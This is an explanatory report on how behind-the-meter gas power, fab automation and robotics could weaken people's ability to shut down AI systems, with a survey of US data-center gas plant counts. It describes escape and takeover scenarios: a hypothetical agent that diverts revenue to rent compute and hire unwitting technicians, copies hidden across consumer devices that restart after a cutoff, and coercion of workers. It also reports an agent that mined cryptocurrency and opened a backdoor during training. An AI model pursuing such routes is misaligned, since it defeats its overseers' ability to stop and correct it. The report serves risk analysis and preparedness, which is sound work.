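# Trends eroding physical chokepoints over AI: on-site power, automated chip plants and robotics

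## What physical leverage over AI consists of

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software, but they run on machines that people build, power, cool and repair. Physical leverage is people's ability to stop or reverse what an AI system does by acting on those machines, the energy and supplies they need, or the labor that maintains them. A physical chokepoint is a site or physical input that people can cut off for this purpose, such as a power line, a gas pipeline, a chip plant or a repair crew. This leverage matters most when software controls have failed, because a system that evades an order to stop still needs electricity.

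Three trends could weaken humans' physical leverage over AI. Data center companies are building their own power plants, chip makers are automating their factories, and robot makers are developing general-purpose robots, which can do many different physical tasks without being rebuilt or reprogrammed for each. Companies pursue all three for ordinary commercial reasons, and any effect on human control is a by-product.

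### The chain that keeps a model running

A large model runs in a data center, on racks of specialized chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, a standard rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculating) in a cabinet a little over two meters tall. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. Fans cannot carry away that much heat, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to water, and large chillers outside the building release it. Without cooling, the equipment overheats. Optical fiber connects the site to outside networks. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes computing, network and energy at such sites as tightly coupled, so a failure in one soon spreads to the others.

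Data centers get electricity from the grid, from generators on site, or from both. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, will need about as much electricity as Seattle. It starts on natural gas burned on site and adds a grid connection later. Companies choose this arrangement because grid connections are scarce (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Engineers call on-site supply behind-the-meter power because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter. They call a site islanded if it can run without a grid connection.

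Most operators also keep diesel generators for emergencies. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* reports that one Amazon data center in Virginia has 93 of them, and that such generators can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored on site. The textbook chapter *Diesel Generators* gives 72 hours or more as a common design target.

All this machinery breaks, and people have to make and install the replacement parts. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that cranks have snapped off small gas engines at data centers, and that turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis developed cracks, because AI computing makes power demand swing faster than most equipment can withstand. The factory lead time for a large diesel generator is typically 8 to 28 weeks.

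Of the physical inputs to AI, chips have the longest supply chain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that one company dominates the supply of advanced AI chips and another dominates their fabrication, in plants called fabs that depend on components from other firms. A data center cannot make a replacement for a dead GPU, so a new one has to be physically delivered.

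Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives a similar list for emergency planning. He names five "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI system: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power. In his account, a system needs all five to function at global scale, but some of them may be enough for it to survive in one place. Autonomous robots are mostly a future dependency, since human technicians now do the work those robots would do.

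### Three levers and their speed

People can act on this chain by switching a site off or entering it, by withholding supplies, or by withholding labor.

Switching off the hardware is the quickest form of physical leverage. Staff who can reach the breakers can stop a data hall in minutes, and if they refuse, police or soldiers can do it in hours or days. But this requires someone at the site or working remote control of it. Cutting the grid connection from outside is much less effective, because diesel generators start within 10 to 20 seconds and a site with three or four days of fuel can keep computing for that long.

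Withholding supplies can take anywhere from hours to years to affect a site. A site on a gas pipeline normally stores little gas, so closing the valve stops its turbines quickly unless it has another fuel. Stored diesel runs out in days. At the 65 to 80 gallons per megawatt-hour that *Diesel Generators* cites, a 100-megawatt site burns roughly half a million gallons in 72 hours, and resupply on that scale is hard to conceal. Withholding spare parts matters only as machines fail. A chip embargo is the slowest to take effect because chips already running keep working, and its effect builds over years as processors fail and everyone else buys better ones.

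Withholding labor also works slowly, reducing a site's power over months, whereas opening a breaker cuts it at once. In an example from *Diesel Generators*, a 100-megawatt data center runs continuously on 50 generators of 2 megawatts each. If each machine averages 10,000 hours between failures, one of the 50 fails about every 200 hours. Normally mechanics repair it while a spare covers the gap. If the mechanics stayed home and the site had two spares, the third failure would be the first to reduce output. It would come after about 25 days and cut the site's power by 2 percent. Half the output would be gone after roughly ten months, probably sooner, because the failure rate assumes regular servicing.

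### A partial seizure

Physical leverage over AI becomes relevant well before AI systems run the world. In a partial seizure, an AI system gains lasting control of some computing, money or machines while human governments still function.

In a fairly modest hypothetical case, a hosting company lets an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) handle its purchasing, accounts and repair orders. The agent diverts some revenue to shell companies, which rent two halls on a 100-megawatt campus with its own gas generators, and copies of the agent start running there. The directors find the missing money and shut down the original, but the copies keep paying rent on time, ordering parts and hiring technicians through an agency. The technicians assume the tenant is a normal business. The courts and police still function, and could shut the copies down in an afternoon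 if they knew which racks to unplug.

Suppose they do find out, but the campus owner or the host country's government profits from the tenant and declines to act. Everyone else then has no fast way to intervene and can only try to restrict the campus's supply of fuel, parts, chips and crews.

In March 2026, Alibaba-backed researchers disclosed that their agent ROME had tried to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to, and had opened a backdoor from its closed environment to the internet. Alarms went off and the attempt ended there, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026).

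*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sorts such events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The rented halls begin as a deviation and become bounded loss of control only if the damage grows large while the tenant remains hard to remove.

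### From some power to permanent loss

The worry is that a partial seizure of power might become total. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gave the best-known explicit argument for this. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant maker Open Philanthropy, set out six premises about the years to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. The premises are that (1) it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that merely look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage; (5) this power-seeking scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power;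 and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Physical leverage matters to the step in Carlsmith's argument from AI causing a trillion dollars of damage to humans permanently losing control. Damage on that scale is about six times that of Hurricane Katrina and falls far short of ending human control. Carlsmith gave this step a 40 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold. He put the probability of the whole argument at about 5 percent, raised it to more than 10 percent in 2022, and described these numbers as subjective and highly unstable.

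Several links of the chain described above are among the obstacles Carlsmith listed. An AI system seeking power would want more computing, but making the hardware can take a lot of time and money. Automated infrastructure would be much easier for it to control than infrastructure that needs human hands, and where it lacked machines it would have to pay, persuade or coerce people. Carlsmith added in a parenthesis that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time such systems exist. If the three trends advance far enough, they will remove one reason for keeping the estimate as low as 40 percent.

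Some philosophers reject an earlier step in the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that one must show not only that power would help an AI system reach its goals, but also that the system would care so little about the consequences that it would accept disempowering humanity to reach them. This objection is serious, but it concerns the motive for seizing power, while leverage concerns whether a seizure can last. That question remains even if the motive belongs to people acting through the AI.

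Carlsmith also considered a case in which humans end up sharing power with an AI system because they cannot remove it or are unwilling to make the sacrifices that removing it would require. He thought this situation would already be dire and doubted that it would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have both the incentive and the opportunity to gain more power. If he is right, how long a system holds partial power matters as much as how much power it first seizes.

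### The endurance test

Whether withholding can end a partial seizure depends on two lengths of time. Endurance is how long the seized system keeps working after outside supplies and human labor stop. Tolerance is how long people can bear to keep the cutoff going. Withholding works when

*endurance < tolerance*.

The test is this report's own device and does not come from the literature.

A campus's endurance depends on which necessary input runs out first. With ten years of fuel but only one month's worth of working coolant pumps, it can last about a month. Tolerance depends on what else loses power. Refusing diesel to one rented campus barely affects its neighbors, so people could keep that up for years, but they could not sustain a regional blackout nearly as long. *Diesel Generators* cites a US National Institutes of Health recommendation that medical and research facilities hold enough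 fuel for 24 to 48 hours, while data centers commonly hold enough for 72 hours or more. Unless deliveries reach the hospitals and not the campus, the hospitals lose power first and the cutoff fails the test.

Each of the three trends affects the left-hand side, endurance. A site with its own generators can keep running after it loses the grid, though most such sites still need gas from outside. Automated fabs would let a seized system replace worn-out hardware, provided it controlled the fab and the fab's suppliers. Robots would do the work that people withheld. The input that runs out first limits endurance, so progress on one input may change little by itself. Uninterrupted power, for example, is of limited use once the servers have failed. If all the gaps were closed, the system could run indefinitely and would be what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI.

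A society can become less able to tolerate an AI shutdown even while it keeps the physical means to carry one out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organizations that keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly difficult to intervene because finance, logistics or medicine has no workable alternative. Fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions reduce the disruption that intervening would cause. Gruetzemacher argues for similar preparation in food supply, medicines and backup power, reasoning that leaders are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they expect their countries to get through it. The final step in his escalation scheme is a widespread emergency shutdown of power and production, which would probably affect billions of people by interrupting medical care and supplies of food and water.

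### Acting, agreeing and making it last

The test covers only whether people can act, not whether they will notice the problem and agree to act, or whether the result will last.

Outsiders can spot large AI data centers more easily than they can tell what runs inside them. The sites' cooling equipment shows up in satellite images, and Epoch AI's *Data centers* tracks 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. But outsiders often do not know who is using the computers. Computing is also spread across many places. The 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide by late 2025. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats a rogue system confined to a few easily located data centers as the optimistic case, and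 warns that tracking one down could otherwise be effectively impossible. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies can turn off individual servers, but no single switch turns off a powerful system spread over many computers. Even people who have found the right servers may hesitate to shut them down, because shutdowns are expensive and the evidence may be unclear.

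Cutting the power may not stop an AI system permanently, because a model is a set of files and files survive a power cut. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes it before the power comes back on. He imagines a system that has split its files among thousands of consumer devices and left behind a small program to monitor the news. When governments are reported to be relaxing the cutoff, the program restarts the system, which has learned from its failed attempt. One sure remedy, he writes, is to leave some or all of the cutoff in place indefinitely, though people would have to tolerate it for just as long. Replacing the network and computing hardware outright would also be almost certain to work, but he thinks this is unlikely unless the damage had already come close to existential.

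## The theoretical argument: what AI would need to do without people

People work at almost every point in the chain that keeps a model running, so an AI system that removed humanity today would probably shut itself down too. An essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, makes this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI system would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. The essay argues that the AI system would lose such a conflict too.

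People run the power plants and the grid, and they make and install replacement parts. They also run the mines and fabs needed to make new chips. According to AI Impacts, GPUs last about five to seven years, and only a few firms can carry out each step in replacing them. Much of their engineers' skill has never been written down. Without people, AI could run for at most about the lifetime of its GPUs, and most sites would run out of diesel or piped gas much sooner.

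A very capable system might work out all these jobs for itself. AI Impacts accepts this but points out that the system could not be sure of its skills without practicing them, and practice is hard to hide. It would be much easier to notice an AI system making semiconductors or running its own grid than lying about its goals. Better robots would solve only part of the problem, because running a fab takes skills that very few people have, even though most have excellent hands.

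The argument shows that killing everyone would be a reckless gamble for a system with long-term goals. A system that has no such goals or overrates its abilities might still take it. The argument also doesn't prove that the gamble would fail. A surviving system would have all the world's chips, solar panels and spare parts, and it could run a few machines carefully while stripping the rest for parts. Whether that would give it enough time depends on how fast the equipment fails and what robots the system already controls.

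### What self-sufficiency demands

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, turns the same observation into a milestone for forecasters. Cotra wanted something more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", a term so loose that people were arguing about whether it had already arrived. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

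To keep running on hardware like today's, AI systems would at minimum have to direct large numbers of robots to repair power equipment and buildings, and to replace whatever they could not repair. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those gains would run out. They would then need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power plants. To keep growing over the long run, they would also need new technology, because materials run short, industry heats and pollutes its surroundings, and rare events such as geomagnetic storms can destroy equipment.

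Cotra's standard is much higher than a partial seizure requires, because a seized system only has to last longer than people will tolerate the cutoff. A campus with its own fuel and three years of spare parts is far from self-sufficient, but it would survive a blockade that its neighbors could sustain for only one year.

The definition also depends on what people have installed. AI systems that could maintain power plants would not be self-sufficient if human crews still did the work. If the crews disappeared, the systems might struggle to build enough robots in time. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots are common, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are.

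### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages that any sector of the economy could pass through. Cotra defines them by comparing a sector's normal output, *Y*, with what its machines could produce alone, *M*, and what its people could produce alone, *P*.

| Stage | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *M* > 0 | Farming falls short: with no people, the tractors stand idle |
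| Parity | *M* > *P* | Farming falls short: people alone would grow a little food, machines alone none |
| Supremacy | *M* > *Y* | Chess has passed it: a human partner only slows the computer down |

Cotra uses farming to show that a sector can rely on machines for nearly all its output and still produce nothing without people. Yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent if farmers lost their machines, and by 100 percent if there were no farmers, just as they would have in the year 1000. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines depend on each other.

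Cotra applies the stages to two sectors in particular. The first is AI research, which means designing better models, and she thinks machines are close to adequacy there. The second is AI production, which covers the physical work of making and running AI systems, from fab equipment to power plants. This is the sector that matters for physical leverage. She expects progress in research to carry over into production, because better AI systems would learn physical skills from far less data.

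If all human labor were lost, machines that were barely adequate at production could still keep some AI systems running. In a simplified example, people and machines together make 10 million chips a year and each chip lasts six years, which supports a fleet of 60 million. If the machines alone could make only 5 percent as many, or 500,000 a year, the fleet would shrink by 95 percent and settle at 3 million. This assumes that the machines could also maintain the fabs, mines and power plants well enough to sustain that output.

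Adequacy would also be hard to observe, because no company would hand its operations to machines that could barely run them. Machines could therefore pass through this stage without anyone testing for it.

### Holding power while still needing people

An AI system would need to be self-sufficient to outlive humanity, but not to rule over it. It could pay, deceive or threaten technicians to do physical work for it. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while relying on people for important physical tasks.

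Extinction and takeover therefore need separate arguments. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates a roughly 25 percent chance of human extinction if misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict with people's) take over. That number is a guess, but it implies that some people would probably survive a takeover, though without control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future even if people remained alive and prosperous.

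A mathematical model supports the narrower claim about extinction. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats AI systems as competing populations that sometimes fail and that people can restore. If the systems cannot restore themselves, they cannot drive the human population to zero, because fewer people would restore fewer systems, which would then do less harm. This protection weakens as the systems learn to recover on their own. The result depends on the growth rules Lo and Zhao chose, and it concerns how many people survive, not who is in charge.

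Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, looks at bargaining instead. He asks when an AI system that cares nothing for people would still leave them at least as well off as they were before AI. In his model this requires

*(1 − θ) + γ > x*.

Here *θ* is the fraction of its full output that the AI system could produce without people, so 1 − *θ* measures its dependence on them. The term *γ* is the damage people could do to it in a conflict, as a fraction of its potential output, and *x* is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before. If the system could produce 70 percent of its output alone and people could destroy another 5 percent, their leverage would be 0.35. That would exceed a required share of 0.2, so an acceptable deal might exist. If the system could produce 90 percent alone, leverage would fall to 0.15 and no such deal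 would be possible, even though the system would still need people for 10 percent of its output.

The system's dependence on workers also gives them little power if it can replace them with others. Mohseni shows that when several identical groups can supply the same input, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no deal, however badly the system needs the input. A technician who walks out of the rented halls gains no leverage if the agency sends another the next morning. People have leverage only if they can hold out together or do something that nobody else can.

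### The number of people needed

AI Impacts argues that coercion would be difficult because an AI system would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live all over the world. The strength of this argument depends on how many people are needed, meaning the smallest human workforce that could keep existing AI systems from running down.

Nobody has measured how many people AI systems need. In a conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, agree that the number should fall as automation spreads but disagree about how far. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. She argues that the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand matters a great deal, because a small group of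 coerced workers or willing defectors would be enough if AI systems needed only a thousand.

An AI system that needed ten million workers would have to win over about one in every 800 people alive today. That would take something like a government, and at $50,000 each, the workers' wages would come to $500 billion a year. If the system needed only a thousand workers, or one person in 8 million, their wages would be $50 million a year, which a medium-sized company could pay, and they could live on one guarded site. The number needed must also include the people who feed the workers and provide their medical care, unless the rest of the economy is still doing so.

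*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can question or refuse orders. Large numbers also protect people here, because a ruler who depends on millions must keep many of them at least grudgingly willing, while one who depends on a thousand can select them for loyalty.

A small workforce of irreplaceable specialists would still have leverage, perhaps more per person than before, since a few of them could stop everything by striking together. But that leverage would be theirs, not humanity's. In an example Mohseni computed, a small group controlling an essential input stays better off than it was before AI until the system is almost independent, while everyone else comes to depend on the system's goodwill much earlier.

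Lee doubts that the number of people needed could fall to a few thousand. He argues that machines may do 99 percent of a job, but someone still has to be there for the last 1 percent, and the work sites are far apart. Someone has to be at the mine in Chile, while others climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect fiber. This is a good objection to a very low number if the AI population is as large as today's, but it is weaker for a seized system that needs only enough computing for itself and can use stockpiled materials for years.

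The skills those people need matter as much as their number. Cotra raises the possibility that unskilled workers could wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI system's instructions. Lee thinks this would become possible well before robots could do everything, but doubts that people would put up with it. Such workers would be easy to replace, so by Mohseni's reasoning they would have almost no bargaining power even if the system needed millions of them.

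If AI needed only a small number of people, the last of them would also be easier to replace. Lee remarks that if an AI system needed only a thousand humanlike bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Robots too unreliable to replace 10 million workers might therefore be good enough to replace the last thousand.

The number could also fall without robots. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that AI would depend less on specialized hardware if capable models needed less computing. A system that could run on ordinary computers could use far more of the machines that already exist and would have much less need for new ones.

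### Robots, or something smaller

To do without people, an AI system would need another way to act on the physical world. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that this is the core of any scenario in which AI rules a world without humans. The essay assumes there is no superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or nanotechnology. In its scenario, an AI system first gains control of one country, probably through human figureheads, and then has robots build more robots there until they can run an economy.

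The requirement is useful to defenders because such a project would be enormous. According to the essay, the robotic economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, chip fabs would be the main difficulty, and the project could be hard to hide. The essay also suggests that construction might take around a year, but offers no calculation to support this.

Very small machines could avoid much of that visible construction. Cotra imagines AI systems eventually running inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She suggests that superintelligent systems in a data center might get there by directing people and robots in laboratory research until they had small, partly biological machines that could reproduce. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*,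 from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that a superintelligence could use human infrastructure for as long as it needed to, then use existing robots or biological laboratories to build its own replacement for that infrastructure.

If such machines worked, they could multiply fast. One machine with the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, would become roughly a ton of machines after 60 doublings. At three hours per doubling, that would take about a week if raw materials and energy did not run short. People tracking the number of factory robots would get no warning of this growth.

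Bacteria show that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but not that anyone could design versions that run AI models, generate electricity or repair a data center. Lee compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build airliners but still cannot build a bird that feeds itself and lands on a branch. He suspects that artificial equivalents of living tissue could take decades to develop. Cotra replies that it is hard to put a very low limit on what systems much smarter than people could discover. Nobody can settle this disagreement with present evidence, but people can watch the early research, which needs laboratories, materials and probably human staff until the first machines work.

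### From capability to deployment

Cotra's view of the future depends on companies adopting new technology quickly. She expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to race to use AI systems once those systems can handle every part of their own production. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. She argues that the AI industry faces fairly light regulation and likes new technology, and that an AI company could move into a supplier's business if the supplier automated too slowly.

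There are reasons to expect a longer delay. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan) discusses the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers have to test some products in real conditions to find out how they fail, which takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Lee argues that a specialized machine that does 95 to 99 percent of a job, with a person hired for the rest, will often be cheaper than a robot that does it all. Competition could therefore sharply reduce the number of people needed but leave it well above zero. But an AI system trying to become independent would have a reason to pay for the expensive final step of automation that companies had skipped.

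Companies can have an incentive to automate work without being able to do so, as in data center construction. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes skilled labor as a constraint on AI growth comparable to chips and power. A shortage of electricians and pipefitters gives companies a strong reason to automate those trades, but in April 2025 Google announced a $10 million grant to train more electricians.

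For AI to do without people, machines must be able to do every job that its hardware depends on, someone must have put them to work in those jobs, and the machines must replace equipment at least as fast as it wears out. These conditions alone don't determine when this will happen, which also depends on how soon companies build such machines and put them to work. Cotra and Lee mostly agree on the conditions, but Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Records from power plants, fabs and robot fleets can be used to test part of that disagreement, because they show how long companies take to put a working technology into general use. If the usual delay is ten years rather than two, people will still be working in the supply chain long after machines could have replaced them.

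## Counts of gas power built at data centers

Few data centers ran on their own gas turbines when Elon Musk's xAI began doing so in Memphis in 2024. By October 2026, US developers had announced more than 100 gas plants to power data centers directly, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Together they could generate over 115 gigawatts, more than twice California's peak demand. Companies had finished or started only a small part of that capacity, so the announcements are a poor guide to how many sites could already run without the grid.

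### Why developers build their own plants

Developers mainly want to open sooner. After they request a grid connection, planners spend years studying what new transmission lines or transformers the site would need. Newsroom America reports that the wait can reach a decade. *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026), an article from the energy nonprofit RMI, links to a report of seven-year waits in Virginia.

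Waiting for a grid connection is expensive. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 report from his data firm Cleanview, Michael Thomas estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 400-megawatt site that opens two years early would bring in at least $8 billion more. But an operator that builds its own power plant takes on the plant's cost and the risk that it breaks down (S&P Global, 2026).

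Combined-cycle plants, the most efficient gas plants, burn gas in one turbine and use the hot exhaust to make steam for another. A large one can take up to 80 months to bring into service. Smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells (which turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it) take about 18 to 24 months, according to Haubert (2026) in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, a release from the energy data company Enverus. So developers mostly choose the faster equipment. According to Cleanview figures cited by Hausfather (2026) in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, about 46 percent of the planned mix is simple-cycle turbines, which waste their exhaust heat, and about 34 percent is piston engines. Some developers have bought generators on truck trailers or turbines designed for warships. One placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic,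 which had never sold a power generation product.

Batteries help these machines handle the fast power swings of AI computing, which happen because chips working on the same training run tend to start and pause together. A battery covers the difference until the engine adjusts its output, but it can't make up for missing fuel for long.

A site without grid backup also needs spare generators. Enverus estimates that a plant made of engines or fuel cells can be reliable with as little as 10 percent more capacity than the site uses, while one made of large turbines needs about 50 percent more. Plants with many small units need less spare capacity because losing one engine out of hundreds barely reduces their output.

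Some on-site plants are a bridge, supplying power only until the site connects to the grid. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Vantage Data Centers site in Virginia that has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the utility could not connect it for years. Vantage plans to join the grid eventually. Other sites use both grid power and their own plant from the start. According to Latitude Media's summary of a February 2026 note, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found only a handful of developers attempting fully islanded sites, which have no grid connection and no plans for one, since grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable. But they thought sites could rely on bridge power for up to ten years.

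*Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a report from Bloomberg's energy research arm, BloombergNEF, warns that owners may have a financial reason to keep "temporary" bridge plants running after the grid connection arrives. BloombergNEF is concerned about emissions, but such a site would also be harder to switch off from outside than one with no grid connection, because people would have to cut two separate supplies.

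### How many plants exist

Cleanview's analysts searched hundreds of permits, company filings and press releases, then checked each project in satellite images. Air permits were especially useful because they often list the exact turbine models. By mid-2026 they had found plans for 59 US data centers to generate about 90 gigawatts of their own power, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. About 2 percent of this (2 gigawatts) was operating, 1.2 percent was under construction, 36 percent had permits, and the remaining 60 percent had only been announced or was in early planning.

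xAI's two sites in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and 2, had 1,498 megawatts of gas turbines, about three quarters of the operating total. Satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines at the sites and foundations for many more.

The images also corrected public accounts that had overstated or missed construction. The developer Fermi America describes its Project Matador as under construction, but Cleanview saw no noticeable building work there for months, because Fermi had no tenant and so could not raise money. In October 2026, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) showed a finished plant at Novva's West Jordan site that was among the largest of its kind in operation and had received almost no press coverage.

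In the mid-2026 report, Thomas expected 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts to be operating by the end of the year and 5 to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. The high figure for 2027 assumes that every project with a signed tenant finishes on time. The low figure assumes that many run into problems like those of Nebius, a Microsoft supplier that was struggling to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant in New Jersey. Seven of the nine blocks of computing in Nebius's $17.4 billion deal with Microsoft depend on that plant.

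Actual growth has been faster than this. Newsroom America reports that Cleanview counted 4.9 gigawatts operating in November 2026. That is one and a half times the top of the range for the end of the year and almost equal to the low estimate for the end of 2027. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since Cleanview rebuilt its tracker in October to follow each generating unit and update daily.

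Cleanview's construction figures are harder to reconcile. In mid-2026, 1.2 percent of 90 gigawatts, or about 1.1 gigawatts, was under construction. Thomas wrote in October that this capacity had roughly quadrupled, which would put it at a little over 4 gigawatts, but Newsroom America reports 15.8. If both the fourfold growth and the 15.8 are right, the mid-2026 figure should have been about 4 gigawatts, and Cleanview may have revised it when it changed its method.

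Other counts also suggest that 1.1 gigawatts was too low. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that in March BloombergNEF found about 7.5 gigawatts under construction, using permits, news reports and company announcements. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, an August 2026 analysis by Martos for the research group Global Energy Monitor, counted 16.9 gigawatts. Analysts can reasonably disagree about when construction begins, because a developer may clear the ground long before any generators arrive.

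Totals for planned capacity differ even more. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) gives BloombergNEF's newest figure, with a warning that it is not a forecast.

| Count | Date (2026) | What it covers | Planned or in development | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | March | On-site gas worldwide, almost 90% of projects in the US | 114 GW | about 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
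| Thomas | Mid-year | On-site power at US data centers | about 90 GW | about 1.1 GW | about 2 GW |
| Martos | August | US gas plants meant to power data centers directly | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | not given |
| EconoTimes | November | Gas plants proposed alongside data centers worldwide | 181 GW, of which 165 GW in the US | not given | not given |
| Newsroom America | November | On-site gas at US data centers | over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |

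The counts differ partly because they were made at different times, and developers were announcing new plants every month. New Vision's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, gave Cleanview's total as 97 gigawatts in August. The counts also differ in the areas they cover and which plants they include.

Enverus's number is much smaller because it is a forecast of electricity use. The company expects on-site power to meet 22.5 gigawatts of new US data center demand between 2026 and 2030, about 36 percent of the capacity data centers add in those years. Meeting that demand would take roughly 28 gigawatts of generating capacity, including spare generators, if data centers need the same margin as the other industrial sites in the forecast. So Enverus in effect expects developers to build about a quarter of the capacity that Cleanview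 had counted as announced by October.

The research firm SemiAnalysis predicts in *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) that on-site power will supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028, and that yearly equipment sales will pass 50 gigawatts by 2029. That one year's sales would exceed the total Enverus expects by 2030. Large buyers are committing to on-site power. Microsoft signed for more than 5 gigawatts in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis (2026), and Google, long the most reluctant of the big companies, is installing 930 megawatts. Thomas wrote in October that Anthropic had gone from an insignificant buyer to one of the largest.

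With 15.8 gigawatts under construction, the low end of Thomas's range for 2027 looks too low, but this doesn't show which forecast for 2030 is right. On-site power is still the exception. *Reconciling the Value of Grid Interconnection and Speed to Power*, from the electricity research institute EPRI, states that nearly all data centers depend on the grid.

### Who can still cut the power

A utility can disconnect an ordinary data center at the substation. If the site makes its own electricity, the utility loses that option, and those who can stop the site are its gas supplier, its permitting agencies and the power plant's crew.

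A case in New Mexico shows that the second group can delay even a very large project. Project Jupiter, a data center for Oracle and OpenAI in Santa Teresa, is to have a 2.45-gigawatt power plant on site. The pipeline company Energy Transfer wanted to bring gas to it across state trust land. State Land Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard refused in March 2026. She refused again in July (Schulz 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*). She cited environmental concerns and the small revenue for the state (D'Ammassa 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). She also argued that the pipeline would benefit the project's investors and do nothing for state lands (KSFR 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*). Cleanview's satellite analysis suggests that the project will probably miss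 its 2027 opening date.

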